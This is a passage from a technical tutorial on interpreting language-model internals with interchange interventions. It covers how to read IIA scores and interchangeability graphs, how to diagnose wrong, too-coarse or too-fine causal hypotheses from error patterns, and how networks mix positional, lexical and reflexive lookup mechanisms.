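Ordinary DAS is trained only to produce the intended change. Huang and colleagues introduced a version called multi-task DAS, or MDAS, which is also trained to leave the other attributes alone. For the language of cities in Llama2-7B, they report these results:

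| Tested on | Method | Language changes as intended | Other attributes stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cities | DAS | 74% | 36% |
| New cities | MDAS | 52% | 86% |
| New wordings | DAS | 54% | 28% |
| New wordings | MDAS | 20% | 90% |

MDAS protects the other attributes much better, but it changes the language less often. Huang and colleagues found that language and country were especially hard to separate, whichever method they used.

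Li and colleagues applied MDAS to language in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, and got an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data. The graph had a density of about 10% and contained one bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of around 98%. Cities with other languages were in a third group with a very low IIA. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features predicted the groups with 90% accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that MDAS isolated language only by collapsing its representation into a few coarse clusters.

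But an exchange with no effect would produce nearly the same map. The hypothesis predicts no change when both cities are English-speaking, so an exchange that does nothing counts as a success for that pair, but as a failure for an English-speaking and a Spanish-speaking city. If 30% of the cities were English-speaking and 15% Spanish-speaking, pairs within those two groups would make up about 11% of the total (0.30² + 0.15²), which is close to the measured density.

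The IIA of 98% is therefore not evidence that the subspace carries English or Spanish. To find out whether it does, the researcher would have to look at exchanges between the two buckets and record how often the answer changes, and to what. If the answer almost never changes, the subspace probably has little effect on language. If it changes to something wrong, the subspace has an effect, but not the one the hypothesis predicts. In either case, the researcher should look for a better site before revising the hypothesis.

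### What the pattern of failures suggests

Together with the earlier examples, these experiments suggest some rough rules for reading the graph:

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| One bucket holds almost everything, and the failures are scattered | The hypothesis fits, apart from noise or borderline inputs | Inspect the inputs that fail most often |
| Two or more buckets, with failures mainly between them | The hypothesis lacks a distinction | Find what differs between the buckets and test it as a variable |
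| One bucket with many informative pairs, and a sparse remainder | The hypothesis is right for some inputs only | Look for another mechanism in the remainder |
| Each bucket contains only one value of the variable | The exchange has little effect, or works in one direction only | Go back to the choice of site |
| No large bucket | The hypothesis or the site is wrong, or the network uses heuristics | Try other sites and hypotheses |

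In the network with two copies of a yes/no variable, exchanging one copy could change the answer from yes to no, but not from no to yes. The graph joins two inputs only if both directions succeed, so it would have one bucket for yes and another for no. The hypothesis is correct and the exchange missed the other copy, but the two buckets make it look as if the hypothesis lacks a distinction. A researcher could identify the problem from the raw results, because all the failures involve a yes source and a no base. Researchers should keep the result for each direction as well as the finished graph.

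### A wrong hypothesis can pass inside a bucket

Selecting inputs on which a hypothesis succeeds can also hide its mistakes. The LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives an example. A system has two inputs, X1 and X2, but only X1 affects the output. If the inputs are limited to (0, 0) and (1, 1), a high-level model in which X2 determines the output passes every test. It fails on (1, 0), where the system outputs 1 and the model predicts 0.

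A bucket can create the same situation, as it did with C and the final answer in the logic task. The only way to tell the two apart is to use inputs outside the bucket.

A commenter on the post argued that explanations limited to a narrow set of inputs are still useful, but should state the condition under which they hold, such as "X1 equals X2". The author replied that the condition makes the predictions correct without making the explanation right. Both points are reasonable, because the hypothesis with its condition is enough to predict how the network will behave on familiar inputs, but predicting its behavior on unfamiliar ones requires finding out which of the two quantities it actually uses.

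### The limits of the method

Li and colleagues name two main limits. The method needs a task and a candidate hypothesis to start with, so it can't discover an algorithm without any guidance. They also tested mostly single-variable hypotheses. If several variables interact, small errors in each may add up until no large bucket is left, as in the example where four good variables gave a density of only 66%.

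Researchers can group inputs without first choosing a high-level model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, estimate how much each connection contributes to the network's answer on each input, then group inputs with similar patterns of contribution. For each group they look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour on those inputs. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where the mechanism differs, since similar patterns don't guarantee the same computation.

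Rai and colleagues also tested whether circuits carry over between versions of the same task that differ in wording, complexity or subject matter. In 43 of 136 pairs of versions, each version's circuit also worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. They suggest that when only one circuit carries over, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap.

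Some of these versions differ in which list position the question is about, much as in the Gemma experiment. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first item recovered 93% of the network's normal preference for the right answer on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. This method did not test the positional hypothesis, but its results also show that position affects how the network retrieves the answer. If groups found in this way match the buckets from an interchange experiment, the boundary is less likely to result from the choice of one hypothesis or site.

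## Telling a wrong hypothesis from variables that are too coarse or too fine

As Li and colleagues point out, IIA doesn't show how the failures are distributed over the inputs. It also doesn't show what the network output when it failed. Those wrong outputs are often the best guide to repairing a hypothesis, particularly when they are numbers.

### Errors of exactly ten

Suppose a network adds two digits from 0 to 9, and the hypothesis has one intermediate variable, their sum. The network stores the ones digit of the sum at one site and the carry at another, but the researcher has found only the ones-digit site. If the base input is 3 + 4 and the source input is 8 + 5, the high-level model predicts 13 after the exchange. The network takes the ones digit 3 from the source but keeps the base's carry of 0, so it outputs 3.

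Of the 100 ways to choose two digits, 45 produce a carry. Random pairs therefore divide up as follows:

| Carry in base | Carry in source | Share of pairs | Example (base; source) | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30.25% | 3 + 4; 2 + 6 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 20.25% | 8 + 5; 9 + 7 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 24.75% | 3 + 4; 8 + 5 | 13 | 3 | −10 |
| 1 | 0 | 24.75% | 8 + 5; 3 + 4 | 7 | 17 | +10 |

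The test succeeds when both inputs have the same carry, so IIA is 50.5%. An exchange with no effect would pass only when the two sums are equal, which happens in 6.7% of pairs, so the site matters. Every failure is off by exactly ten, and the sign of the error depends on which input has the carry, as we would expect if the exchange had failed to move a variable worth ten.

The researcher can now look for a second site that holds the carry. Exchanging that site alone would pass only 10% of the tests of the original hypothesis, with errors between −9 and 9, because the ones digit would not be exchanged. Exchanging both sites would pass every test. The earlier failures therefore occurred because the hypothesis's single variable covered two sites and the researcher had exchanged only one, not because the hypothesis was false. Splitting the variable gives a more detailed model that also predicts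 what each site does by itself.

The error of ten is fairly trustworthy evidence here, because a search for the sum rewards the network for giving the whole predicted answer and does not favor an error of ten. But a carry site found by a search trained to find the carry needs the controls for parasite features, because Sutter and colleagues could train a map to add 7 about as easily as 10.

The example has some basis in real models. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that language models use separate circuits for different digit positions when they add or subtract three-digit numbers. But its main intervention experiments leave out problems with carries, so they support separate circuits for the digits but not the claim that the carry has its own site.

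### Errors from a wrong hypothesis

The errors look different if the algorithm itself is wrong. Take a network that adds three numbers x, y and z between 1 and 10, and a hypothesis that a certain site carries x + y. The site really carries y + z. If the source numbers are x′, y′ and z′, the high-level model predicts x′ + y′ + z and the network outputs x + y′ + z′, so the error is

(x − x′) + (z′ − z)

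The error can be any whole number from −18 to 18. The most common value is 0, but it occurs in only 6.7% of random pairs, so IIA is 6.7%, the same as for an exchange with no effect. Nothing about x + y explains the errors, but if the researcher adds a column of predictions from the rival hypothesis, that the site carries y + z, those predictions match the network's output every time.

The 6.7% of tests that pass are exactly the pairs for which the two hypotheses give the same prediction, like the earlier pair, for which both predicted 14.

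Errors that match neither the proposed rule nor any rival rule are harder to interpret. The right hypothesis may not be among those tested, or swapping activations may have put the network into a state it never learned to handle.

### Three ways to coarsen a model

A theory of how detailed models turn into simpler ones helps to list the possible repairs. Geiger and colleagues prove that three operations are enough to produce any alignment between a detailed model and a coarser one:

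- Dropping variables (marginalisation) removes a variable and connects its causes directly to its effects.
- Merging variables treats several variables as one, whose value is the combination of theirs.
- Merging values keeps the variable but treats some of its values as the same.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) discusses an example from earlier work in which 99 people vote on a petition. The detailed model has a variable for each vote and one for the total. The coarser model has a variable for the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33 voters, and one for the outcome, either "accepted" (more than 49 votes) or "rejected". Forming a group merges 33 variables into one, then merges all combinations of votes that have the same number of yes votes. Replacing the total with the outcome merges the total's 100 possible values into two.

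Merging values is safe only if everything later depends on the merged value alone. The petition's outcome depends only on how many people in each group said yes. If one voter had a veto, two groups with 20 yes votes each could lead to different outcomes, and the count would be too coarse.

An example by Geiger and colleagues goes wrong at this step. Their small network outputs the larger of two positive numbers. One unit holds the first number minus the second, and another holds the second minus the first, with negative results replaced by 0. A third unit holds the sum, and the output is half the total of all three. For the input (2, 9), the units hold 0, 7 and 11, so the output is 9. Geiger and colleagues drop the third unit, merge the other two into a pair, then merge the pair's values into a single bit that records which number is larger. The final model uses the bit to choose which number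 to output. They present it as an exact abstraction, and it gives the right answer on every ordinary input.

But an interchange intervention shows that the bit is too coarse. With (2, 9) as base and (7, 3) as source, the intervention replaces the pair (0, 7) with (4, 0). The network outputs half of 4 + 0 + 11, or 7.5. The model with the bit predicts 2, because the bit now indicates that the first number is larger. The network uses the size of the difference, which the bit discards. The previous model, which keeps the pair, correctly predicts 7.5.

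Geiger and colleagues also describe a check to make before running any exchanges. If two inputs put a site in the same state but the high-level model gives them different values, the hypothesis cannot hold at that site. In the digit example, sums of 3 and 13 put the ones-digit site in the same state. Large networks rarely produce exactly the same activations twice, so in practice a researcher would look for inputs whose activations at the site are very close.

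### Variables that are too fine

A variable can pass the test even if it makes finer distinctions than the network represents at the site. This happens when the part of the output the researcher checks depends only on a coarser value.

Suppose the task is now two-digit addition, and the hypothesis is that a site carries the sum of the ones digits, a number from 0 to 18. The site really carries only whether that sum reaches 10. With 27 + 64 = 91 as the base, three sources give:

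| Source | Sum of its ones digits | Predicted answer | Actual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 + 27 | 12 | 92 | 91 |
| 19 + 48 | 17 | 97 | 91 |
| 18 + 11 | 9 | 89 | 81 |

If the researcher scores only the tens digit, all three tests pass, and the hypothesis would also score 100% on every other pair, even though the site cannot distinguish 12 from 17. Scoring the whole answer exposes the mistake. Sources like the first two, which have the same coarse value but different fine values, are the most useful because the hypothesis predicts a different answer for each, while the network gives 91 both times.

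Sometimes no part of the output depends on the finer value. Yablo's bird pecks at anything red, so a model with a variable for the exact shade makes the same predictions as one with a variable for "red or not". Both models pass the test when crimson is exchanged for scarlet. The researcher can still check whether these exchanges change the network's output scores, or its answers to another question about the same input, such as which shade it contains. If they don't, the researcher can merge the shades without losing anything. The finer model may be harmless for prediction, but there is no evidence that the site distinguishes the shades.

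### When the inputs cannot separate two variables

If every sum in the test set is below 10, the sum of two digits equals its ones digit. The hypothesis that scored 50.5% would then score 100% at the same site. The problems without carries in *Modular Arithmetic* are useful for isolating digit positions, but without carries, a column's sum can't be distinguished from its ones digit.

The LessWrong puzzle, in which X1 alone drives the output but always equals X2, is an extreme case. No finite test set can rule out such problems, because for any hypothesis that passes on a given set of inputs, one can construct a network that behaves the same way on those inputs and differently on another. Researchers therefore always have to assume something about the inputs they didn't test.

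A researcher who cannot add an input such as (0, 1) can instead exchange X1 and X2 separately. The original puzzle tests only the intermediate variable. Copying X2 alone from (1, 1) into (0, 0) leaves the output at 0, whereas the model in which the output depends on X2 predicts 1. As Lorenz and Tull explain, interchange tests can use only values that some input produces, but they can combine values from different inputs. However, (0, 1) may be an unnatural state, which carries risks in a trained network.

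The same confusion can arise with carries. If the base is 27 + 64 = 91 and the source is 21 + 64 = 85, replacing the base's carry with the source's changes the answer to 81, and so does copying the tens digit of the source's answer. If the source is 18 + 11 = 29 instead, replacing the carry still gives 81, but copying the tens digit gives 21. *MIB* describes a signal that looked like the carry until it was tested on random pairs, and was probably the tens digit. Its best score for the carry was 65% in Llama-3.1 and no better than chance in Gemma-2.

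Dalton's controlled pairs for Olmo-3 have a similar weakness, because copying the finished digit of the target column would have looked like exchanging its carry. The search failed, so this matters little, but if it had succeeded, Dalton would have needed a second set of pairs to tell the two apart.

### Four hypotheses about Alpaca

In 2023, Wu and colleagues used these tests to compare four hypotheses about how Alpaca checks whether a price falls between two limits. The two hypotheses with limit checks matched Alpaca's own accuracy, while the midpoint and interval hypotheses fell well short of it.

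Wu and colleagues searched Alpaca at layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 of 32, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. For the model with both limits, IIA was 0.83 at layer 10 on a token shortly after the price, compared with 0.53 for a random rotation at the same site. The next four tokens scored much lower, and high scores reappeared at the last token in later layers. They concluded that Alpaca finishes the checks around layer 10 and later copies the results to the last token, where it produces the answer. The midpoint and interval models didn't show this pattern, and instead had some signal at every position.

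The two successful hypotheses can both be true, because dropping the variable for the upper limit from the model with both limits produces the model with the lower limit alone. The more detailed model's slightly lower score (0.86 against 0.90) is not good evidence against it. Wu and colleagues say the likely reason for the difference is that its search has to find two subspaces.

The search for an alignment with the interval hypothesis also covered only tokens from the price onward, but the prompt states the limits before the price. Exchanging the initial representations of the limits would give the network the base price with the source's limits, and it should answer correctly about 85% of the time, as usual. The interval hypothesis's low score is therefore evidence that Alpaca does not carry the interval forward as a single variable, but not that it never represents the interval.

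A yes/no answer has no size of error to examine, so the choice of pairs matters even more. The three invented pairs below distinguish the main hypotheses from one another, and from the possibility that the site carries only the final answer:

| Base | Source | Lower limit | Midpoint | Interval | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00, limits 3.00–7.00 | 6.00, limits 5.00–9.00 | yes | no | no | yes |
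| 3.50, limits 3.00–6.00 | 1.00, limits 2.00–9.00 | no | no | yes | no |
| 4.00, limits 3.00–7.00 | 8.00, limits 2.00–5.00 | yes | yes | yes | no |

In the first row, the source price is above its lower limit. Copying that result into the base leaves the answer at yes, because the base price of 4.00 is also below the base's upper limit. Copying the source's midpoint of 7.00 changes the answer to no, because the base price is 3.00 away from it and half the base range is 2.00. No single row separates all four hypotheses, but the rows together do, because no two columns are the same.

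Wu and colleagues tested whether the alignment depended on the answer words. They learned the alignment on prompts asking for "yes" or "no" and tested it on prompts asking for "True" or "False". The best IIA was 0.83, close to the model's accuracy of 0.84, although scores fell at the last token in the top layers. They think the limit checks are mixed with the chosen answer word there. A site that carried only the word "yes" probably wouldn't work this well with new answer words.

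The alignment also transferred to other prompts. The lower-limit alignment, trained with limits of 5.49 and 8.49, reached an IIA of 0.95 when tested with limits of 2.51 and 5.51. With irrelevant text added before the instruction, the best IIA for the model with both limits was 0.83.

### What later work changes

Wu and colleagues also ran the search on the first layer of a model with random weights. The best alignment reached 69%, slightly above the 66% from always giving the most common answer. They could even make the network prefer the words "dog" and "give". All of these alignments fell to 0% on the tests with changed prompts. They considered this decisive evidence that the Alpaca alignment was not a similar accident.

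The evidence looks less decisive now that Sutter and colleagues have shown that parasite features can survive a test on new words. Wu and colleagues' variables each took up 5–10% of the activation space, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions, so their search had more freedom than the parasite experiments, which used one-dimensional rotations.

It is somewhat reassuring that the same kind of search could not make the midpoint and interval hypotheses fit. But the midpoint and the interval have many possible values, while a limit check has only two, and the theorem about parasites concerns two-valued variables. A fairer control would replace the lower-limit check with another two-valued variable, such as whether the last digit of the price is odd. If a rotation could make that hypothesis score 0.90 too, the original result would mean little. Grant and colleagues could keep Alpaca's activations closer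 to natural ones without lowering IIA, which is some evidence in the study's favour. It seems reasonable to treat the limit checks as the best of the four hypotheses and leave the parasite question open.

### From a table of errors to a better hypothesis

To diagnose a middling score, the researcher should first record more than pass or fail. For each pair, the table needs the predicted answer, the actual answer, the ordinary answers for the base and the source, and the prediction of each rival hypothesis. The failures can then point to a next test:

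| Wrong answers mostly | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Equal the base's ordinary answer | The exchange does too little | Try other sites, or several together |
| Equal the source's ordinary answer | The site carries more than the variable | Try a smaller subspace, or a later variable |
| Are off by a fixed amount, or fail on one kind of input | The exchange leaves a variable behind | Split the variable |
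| Are the same for sources with different predictions | The variable is too fine | Merge those values |
| Match a rival hypothesis | The original hypothesis is wrong | Test the rival on new pairs |
| Match nothing | A disrupted network, or a missing hypothesis | Check for unnatural activations |

To test a split, the researcher finds a site for each part and exchanges the sites separately, then together. Each separate exchange should have the effect predicted for that part, and the joint exchange should have the effect predicted for the original variable. To test a merge, the researcher exchanges values that are the same in the merged model. The network's answers should not change, and preferably its output scores should not either.

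Rivals need a comparison on the pairs where they disagree. If two hypotheses disagree on a share d of the pairs, and the network matches the first on a share w₁ of those pairs and the second on a share w₂, then

IIA₁ − IIA₂ = d · (w₁ − w₂)

Suppose two hypotheses about a yes/no task score 88% and 84% on 1,000 pairs and disagree on 100 of them. Then the network's output matched the first hypothesis in 70 of those 100 pairs and the second in 30. If the pairs are independent, the margin on the 70% is about ±9 points, so the first hypothesis is clearly ahead. Adding more pairs on which the hypotheses disagree would measure the difference better than adding random pairs, nine-tenths of which cannot distinguish the hypotheses.

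The 30 pairs that favour the second hypothesis may be noise if they are scattered across different kinds of input, but if they come mostly from one kind, the network may be using a different mechanism for that kind.

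## When the network uses several mechanisms at once

A network can combine several mechanisms in two ways. It can switch between them, using one mechanism on some inputs and a different one on others. It can also add their effects, running all of them on every input, with each raising the scores of particular answers. The two cases need different high-level models, but they can produce the same IIA.

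Suppose mechanisms A and B each vote for yes or no, and the network answers yes if the total is above zero. On ordinary inputs A and B agree. In each row below the base answer is no, and the source is an input of the same kind whose answer is yes:

| Network and kind of input | Votes of A and B | Total before | After exchanging A | After exchanging B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching, first kind | −4, 0 | −4 | +4 | −4 |
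| Switching, second kind | 0, −4 | −4 | −4 | +4 |
| Adding, A stronger | −3, −1 | −4 | +2 | −2 |
| Adding, B stronger | −1, −3 | −4 | −2 | +2 |

In both networks, exchanging A reverses the answer for one kind of input and not for the other, so the pass rates are equal. But in the switching network, an exchange moves the total by 8 or not at all. In the adding network, it moves the total by 6 or 2, so even failed exchanges have some effect. To tell the two apart, a researcher can plot the change in output scores for every pair. Two clumps, one near zero, suggest switching, and a spread of partial changes suggests adding.

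Partial changes can also come from a second copy of the same variable, or from components that compensate for the intervention. To show that the mechanisms differ, the researcher needs input pairs on which they would produce different answers.

### Combined models for a network that switches

For the switching case, Pîslar and colleagues define a combined causal model built from several high-level models with the same inputs and outputs but different intermediate variables. The researcher divides the inputs into groups and assigns each group to one model. On any input, only the assigned model's variables take values.

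Their illustration divides the three-number addition task by the size of x, the first number. The inputs in this table are new, but the rules are theirs:

| Group | Intermediate variable | Base | Source | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is 3 or less | x + y | (2, 5, 4) | (3, 1, 9) | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| x is 4, 5 or 6 | y + z | (5, 2, 6) | (4, 7, 1) | 5 + 8 = 13 |
| x is 7 or more | x + y + z | (8, 1, 3) | (9, 9, 2) | 20 |

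The last row uses the trivial model, whose only variable is the finished answer, so it doesn't describe how the network computes that answer. In the GPT-2 experiment, it was perfectly accurate at every layer. Exchanging everything at a layer would guarantee this, because the rest of the computation depends only on what that layer contains. The only real finding here is that a 256-dimensional subspace was enough, when each token has 768 dimensions.

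Since the trivial model always fits, a combined model could reach 100% by assigning every input to it. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report a second number, the strength of the hypothesis:

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model / all inputs)

They call the IIA on the assigned inputs the faithfulness. The researcher chooses the lowest acceptable faithfulness, and a search then looks for the greatest strength:

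1. For each non-trivial hypothesis, build an interchangeability graph in which a pair that passes in only one direction counts as half a link.
2. For each hypothesis, go through the unassigned inputs from the best connected to the worst. Build up a group whose average link stays at or above the threshold.
3. Give the largest of these groups to its hypothesis and remove those inputs.
4. Repeat the search on the remaining inputs. Whatever no hypothesis can take goes to the trivial model.

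In an example with eight inputs and a threshold of 0.4, one hypothesis covers five inputs with an average link of 0.45. The second hypothesis has no links among the other three, so the trivial model covers them. The combined model has a strength of 5/8, or about 62%.

### More inputs or fewer errors

Pîslar and colleagues applied the search to layer 7 of the adding network, where every non-trivial hypothesis was only partly accurate. In the middle layers, x + y fitted best of the partial sums. They attribute this to GPT-2 processing its input in order, so that at y it has access to x but not yet to z. The hypothesis that z has its own site did about equally well. The two hypotheses are compatible, since both are true of a layer that has added x and y and still holds z separately.

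At thresholds of 0.9 and above, combinations of hypotheses covered more inputs than their parts did. Combining x + y with x or y alone covered more than any of the three did separately, and combining all the hypotheses covered the most. At 0.8, a single hypothesis could cover as many inputs as a combination.

The researcher has to choose between a claim that covers many inputs with some errors and one that covers fewer inputs with hardly any. Strength is only a rough measure of the second claim's value, because it counts inputs and ignores the content of the hypotheses they are assigned to. Assigning an input to the hypothesis that x has its own site adds as much strength as assigning it to the hypothesis for x + y, although a separate x means only that the network hasn't yet combined it with another value.

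The other task was Boolean logic. Each input has two truth values, X and Y, joined by "and" or "or". There may be a "not" before X, before Y and before the whole expression, which makes 64 possible inputs. A network could work from the inside outwards, or it could first move the outer "not" inwards, using the rule that "not (P and Q)" equals "(not P) or (not Q)". At layer 10 and perfect faithfulness, the results included:

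| Hypotheses | Separately | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| X itself, and X after its own operator | 50% or less | 75% |
| The operator on X, and X after its own operator | 50% or less | 75% |
| The operator on X, and X after both its own and the outer operator | below 50% | 88% |

Much of this apparently large improvement would occur even if the exchange had no effect. One hypothesis is that the site holds X after its own operator, a value that is true for 32 of the 64 inputs. Exchanging it among those 32 should change nothing, so they form a perfect group even if the site is irrelevant. This already gives a strength of 50%. X itself is true in 16 of the other 32 inputs, and these form a perfect group under the hypothesis about X for the same reason. Together, the two groups cover 48 of the 64 inputs, or 75%.

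The 75% results are therefore no better than this baseline. Exchanges that do nothing cannot bring any pair of hypotheses in the table above 75%, so the 88% result is better evidence. Every hypothesis also covered all the inputs at a threshold of 0.8, which is some sign that the exchanges had an effect, since an exchange with no effect would average only about 0.75. The addition task is less vulnerable to this problem, because exchanges with no effect would give each hypothesis a perfect group of at most 100 of the 1,000 inputs.

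### Whether the groups hold on unseen pairs

Pîslar and colleagues do not report testing their groups on held-out data. They chose and scored the groups on the same graphs, which contain every pair of the 1,000 inputs for addition or the 64 for logic. An input enters a group because its exchanges passed, so the group's score partly reflects selection. To find the alignments, they used 256,000 examples for addition, which has a million ordered pairs of inputs, and 4,096 for logic, which equals its number of ordered pairs.

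These are all the inputs the two tasks allow, so a researcher would have to set some aside before forming the groups. The groups would also need a rule, such as "x is 3 or less", because a list of inputs can't be used to make predictions about inputs that aren't on it. Li and colleagues took this step with their classifiers.

The score also excludes pairs from different groups. If the base belongs to the x + y group and the source to the y + z group, the x + y variable is empty in the source, so the combined model has no value to copy. With two groups of equal size, this excludes about half of all pairs.

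A group that holds up on new inputs would still not prove that the network switches between mechanisms. In the adding network at the start of this section, exchanging A passes wherever A has the stronger vote, so those inputs would also form a group. The graphs record only passes and failures, so we would need the output scores or the wrong answers to tell switching from adding.

### Three ways to look up an answer

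Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied a case that looks more like adding. Their networks read a list of statements and answer a question about one of them. A typical base input is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The source is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" The researchers copied the activations at the last token, just before the layer where the network retrieves the answer. They considered three mechanisms:

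| Mechanism | What the exchange copies | Answer after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The place of the relevant statement (second) | jam |
| Lexical | The word in the question (Ann) | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the answer word (pie) | pie |
| None of these | Nothing relevant | tea |

All three mechanisms lead to the same word on an ordinary input, so we can't tell from the network's answers which it uses. With this pair, each mechanism leads to a different answer.

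The reflexive mechanism is useful because a language model can pass information only from earlier words to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", information about Tim can reach the word "tea", but information about tea can't reach the word "Tim". So if the question is "Who loves tea?", the network can't search for a name marked with "tea". Instead, it can find "tea", pick up a pointer to Tim stored there, and follow the pointer back.

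The reflexive mechanism and the trivial model both predict the source's own answer, so this prediction alone cannot show whether the site holds a pointer to the answer or the answer itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this with sources whose answer, such as "cod", does not occur in the base text. A copied answer would still come out as "cod", but a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point to. The network did not answer "cod" at the layer they had chosen, but it did one layer later. The site therefore holds a pointer first and the answer afterwards, and a researcher who had picked the next layer would have found only the trivial model.

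In the middle of a list of 20 statements, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the others came from statements near the one it pointed to, which suggests that it tracked position only roughly. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for most of the rest. The reflexive mechanism mattered more when the question asked for the first item in a statement, and the lexical one when it asked for the last.

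Earlier studies with lists of two or three statements found that position alone explained the behaviour well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated their test with every length from 3 to 20, and position became less reliable in the middle of the list as the list grew. Padding the shorter lists to the same number of words made little difference, so the cause is mainly the number of statements. A high IIA on short inputs therefore doesn't rule out a mixture of mechanisms on longer ones.

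### Fitting the mixture

To describe how the mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote a formula for the score of each statement i in the list:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1[i = i_L] + w_ref[i_R] · 1[i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the statements that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is the bell curve of the normal distribution, centred on i_P with width σ, so position also gives some support to neighbouring statements. The other two terms each add a fixed amount to one statement only. That amount depends on where in the list the statement is. The width also depends on the place in the list:

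σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

where n is the number of statements.

An example with invented weights shows why position loses its influence in the middle of the list. Let w_pos be 20 and the lexical weight 3. Near the start, where σ = 1, the peak of the bell curve adds 8.0 to the statement that position points to, so that statement wins. In the middle, where σ = 4, the curve is wider and lower and its peak adds only 2.0, so the lexical statement wins with 3. If the lexical statement is two places from the positional one, it also gets 1.8 from the curve, for a total of 4.8.

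For each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, the researchers ran 150 exchanges on Gemma-2-2B and averaged the resulting probabilities. They fitted the formula to 70% of these averages and split the rest between validation and testing. The formula has 44 adjustable numbers, too few to store each of the 5,600 training averages separately.

The score is a similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities (one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence), where 1 means that they are identical. The results depend on which item in the statement the question asks for:

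| Version of the formula | First item | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, but position exact | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, with a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
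| Same probability for every statement | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95, compared with 0.44 for the older view that the network looks up an exact position. The older view averages less than a uniform guess, which averages 0.50, because it assigns all the probability to one statement and gets no credit when the network selects the next one.

But comparing 0.95 with 0.44 exaggerates what the extra mechanisms contribute. Position with a bell curve averages 0.76 by itself, so more than half of the improvement comes from making position approximate, and the lexical and reflexive terms account for the rest. The ablations are good evidence that both mechanisms are real. Leaving out the lexical term hardly matters for questions about the first item, and leaving out the reflexive term hardly matters for the last, as we would expect from the order of reading.

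The formula was fitted to averages of 150 runs, so a similarity of 0.95 doesn't mean that it predicts 95% of individual answers. If the network followed position on half of the runs and the name on the other half, the average could look much the same as if it had combined both signals on every run. Other results favour the view that the network adds the signals together. When the lexical and positional statements were close together, the lexical signal became stronger, and when the lexical and reflexive statements were close, the reflexive signal suppressed the lexical one. The formula has no term for this suppression. When the researchers removed the word that the lexical or reflexive mechanism needed, the network fell back on the imprecise positional signal, which suggests that this signal was present all along. The most direct test would be to check whether the scores of all three candidate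 words rise together on single inputs.

The weights also depend on the length of the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler such as "this is a known fact" between the statements. The mix of mechanisms changed little as the text grew to ten times its original length. With more filler than that, the lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional mechanism strengthened slightly but became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, the network had almost no positional information about the first half of the list, apart from the first statement. Using the fitted formula on long documents would therefore require measuring the weights again.

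### The same task in other networks

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found all three mechanisms in each of the nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they tested. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, extended the test to 22 models and 29 tasks and found that the share of answers each mechanism explained varied widely. Among the answers that one of the three mechanisms explained, position accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5-72B but only 22% in Gemma-4-2B.

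Much of this variation correlates with how a network represents word order. In the thirteen models that apply rotary position encoding the same way in every layer, the positional mechanism had the largest share of the three. The other nine models vary the encoding between layers or omit it from some, and in each of them the lexical or reflexive mechanism had the largest share.

These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small networks trained the same way. Limiting some layers to nearby words did not make the network rely less on the positional mechanism. Also removing the position encoding from the layers that see the whole text lowered the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones from 0.30 in the standard network to 0.14. Even in the standard network, the lexical mechanism dominated on this task, so the proportions depend on both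 the task and the network.

Training data can also change how much a network relies on each mechanism. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) describes a model trained only on text that relied mainly on position, while a version also trained on images mostly matched the content of the items. Adding noise to the text training increased matching by content, but the model still relied mostly on position. The balance measured in one network is therefore weak evidence about the balance in another, even if both contain the same mechanisms.

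### How many mechanisms there are depends on the description

An older example shows that researchers can also disagree about whether two mechanisms are different. In modular addition, numbers wrap around, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59. The networks placed the numbers on circles, and the researchers identified two algorithms for adding them. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points and finds which slice of the circle it lies in. Which algorithm a network appeared to learn depended on its width and on how much it could adjust its attention, and hybrids seemed possible.

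The Pizza networks are also a clear case of adding. If two numbers lie on opposite sides of a circle, their midpoint is near the centre, where all the slices meet, and the method fails. A network can compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, since two numbers opposite each other on one circle need not be opposite on another. Accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle and 91.4% with three. Testing a single circle would therefore give a middling score with regular failures, although the network as a whole was always right.

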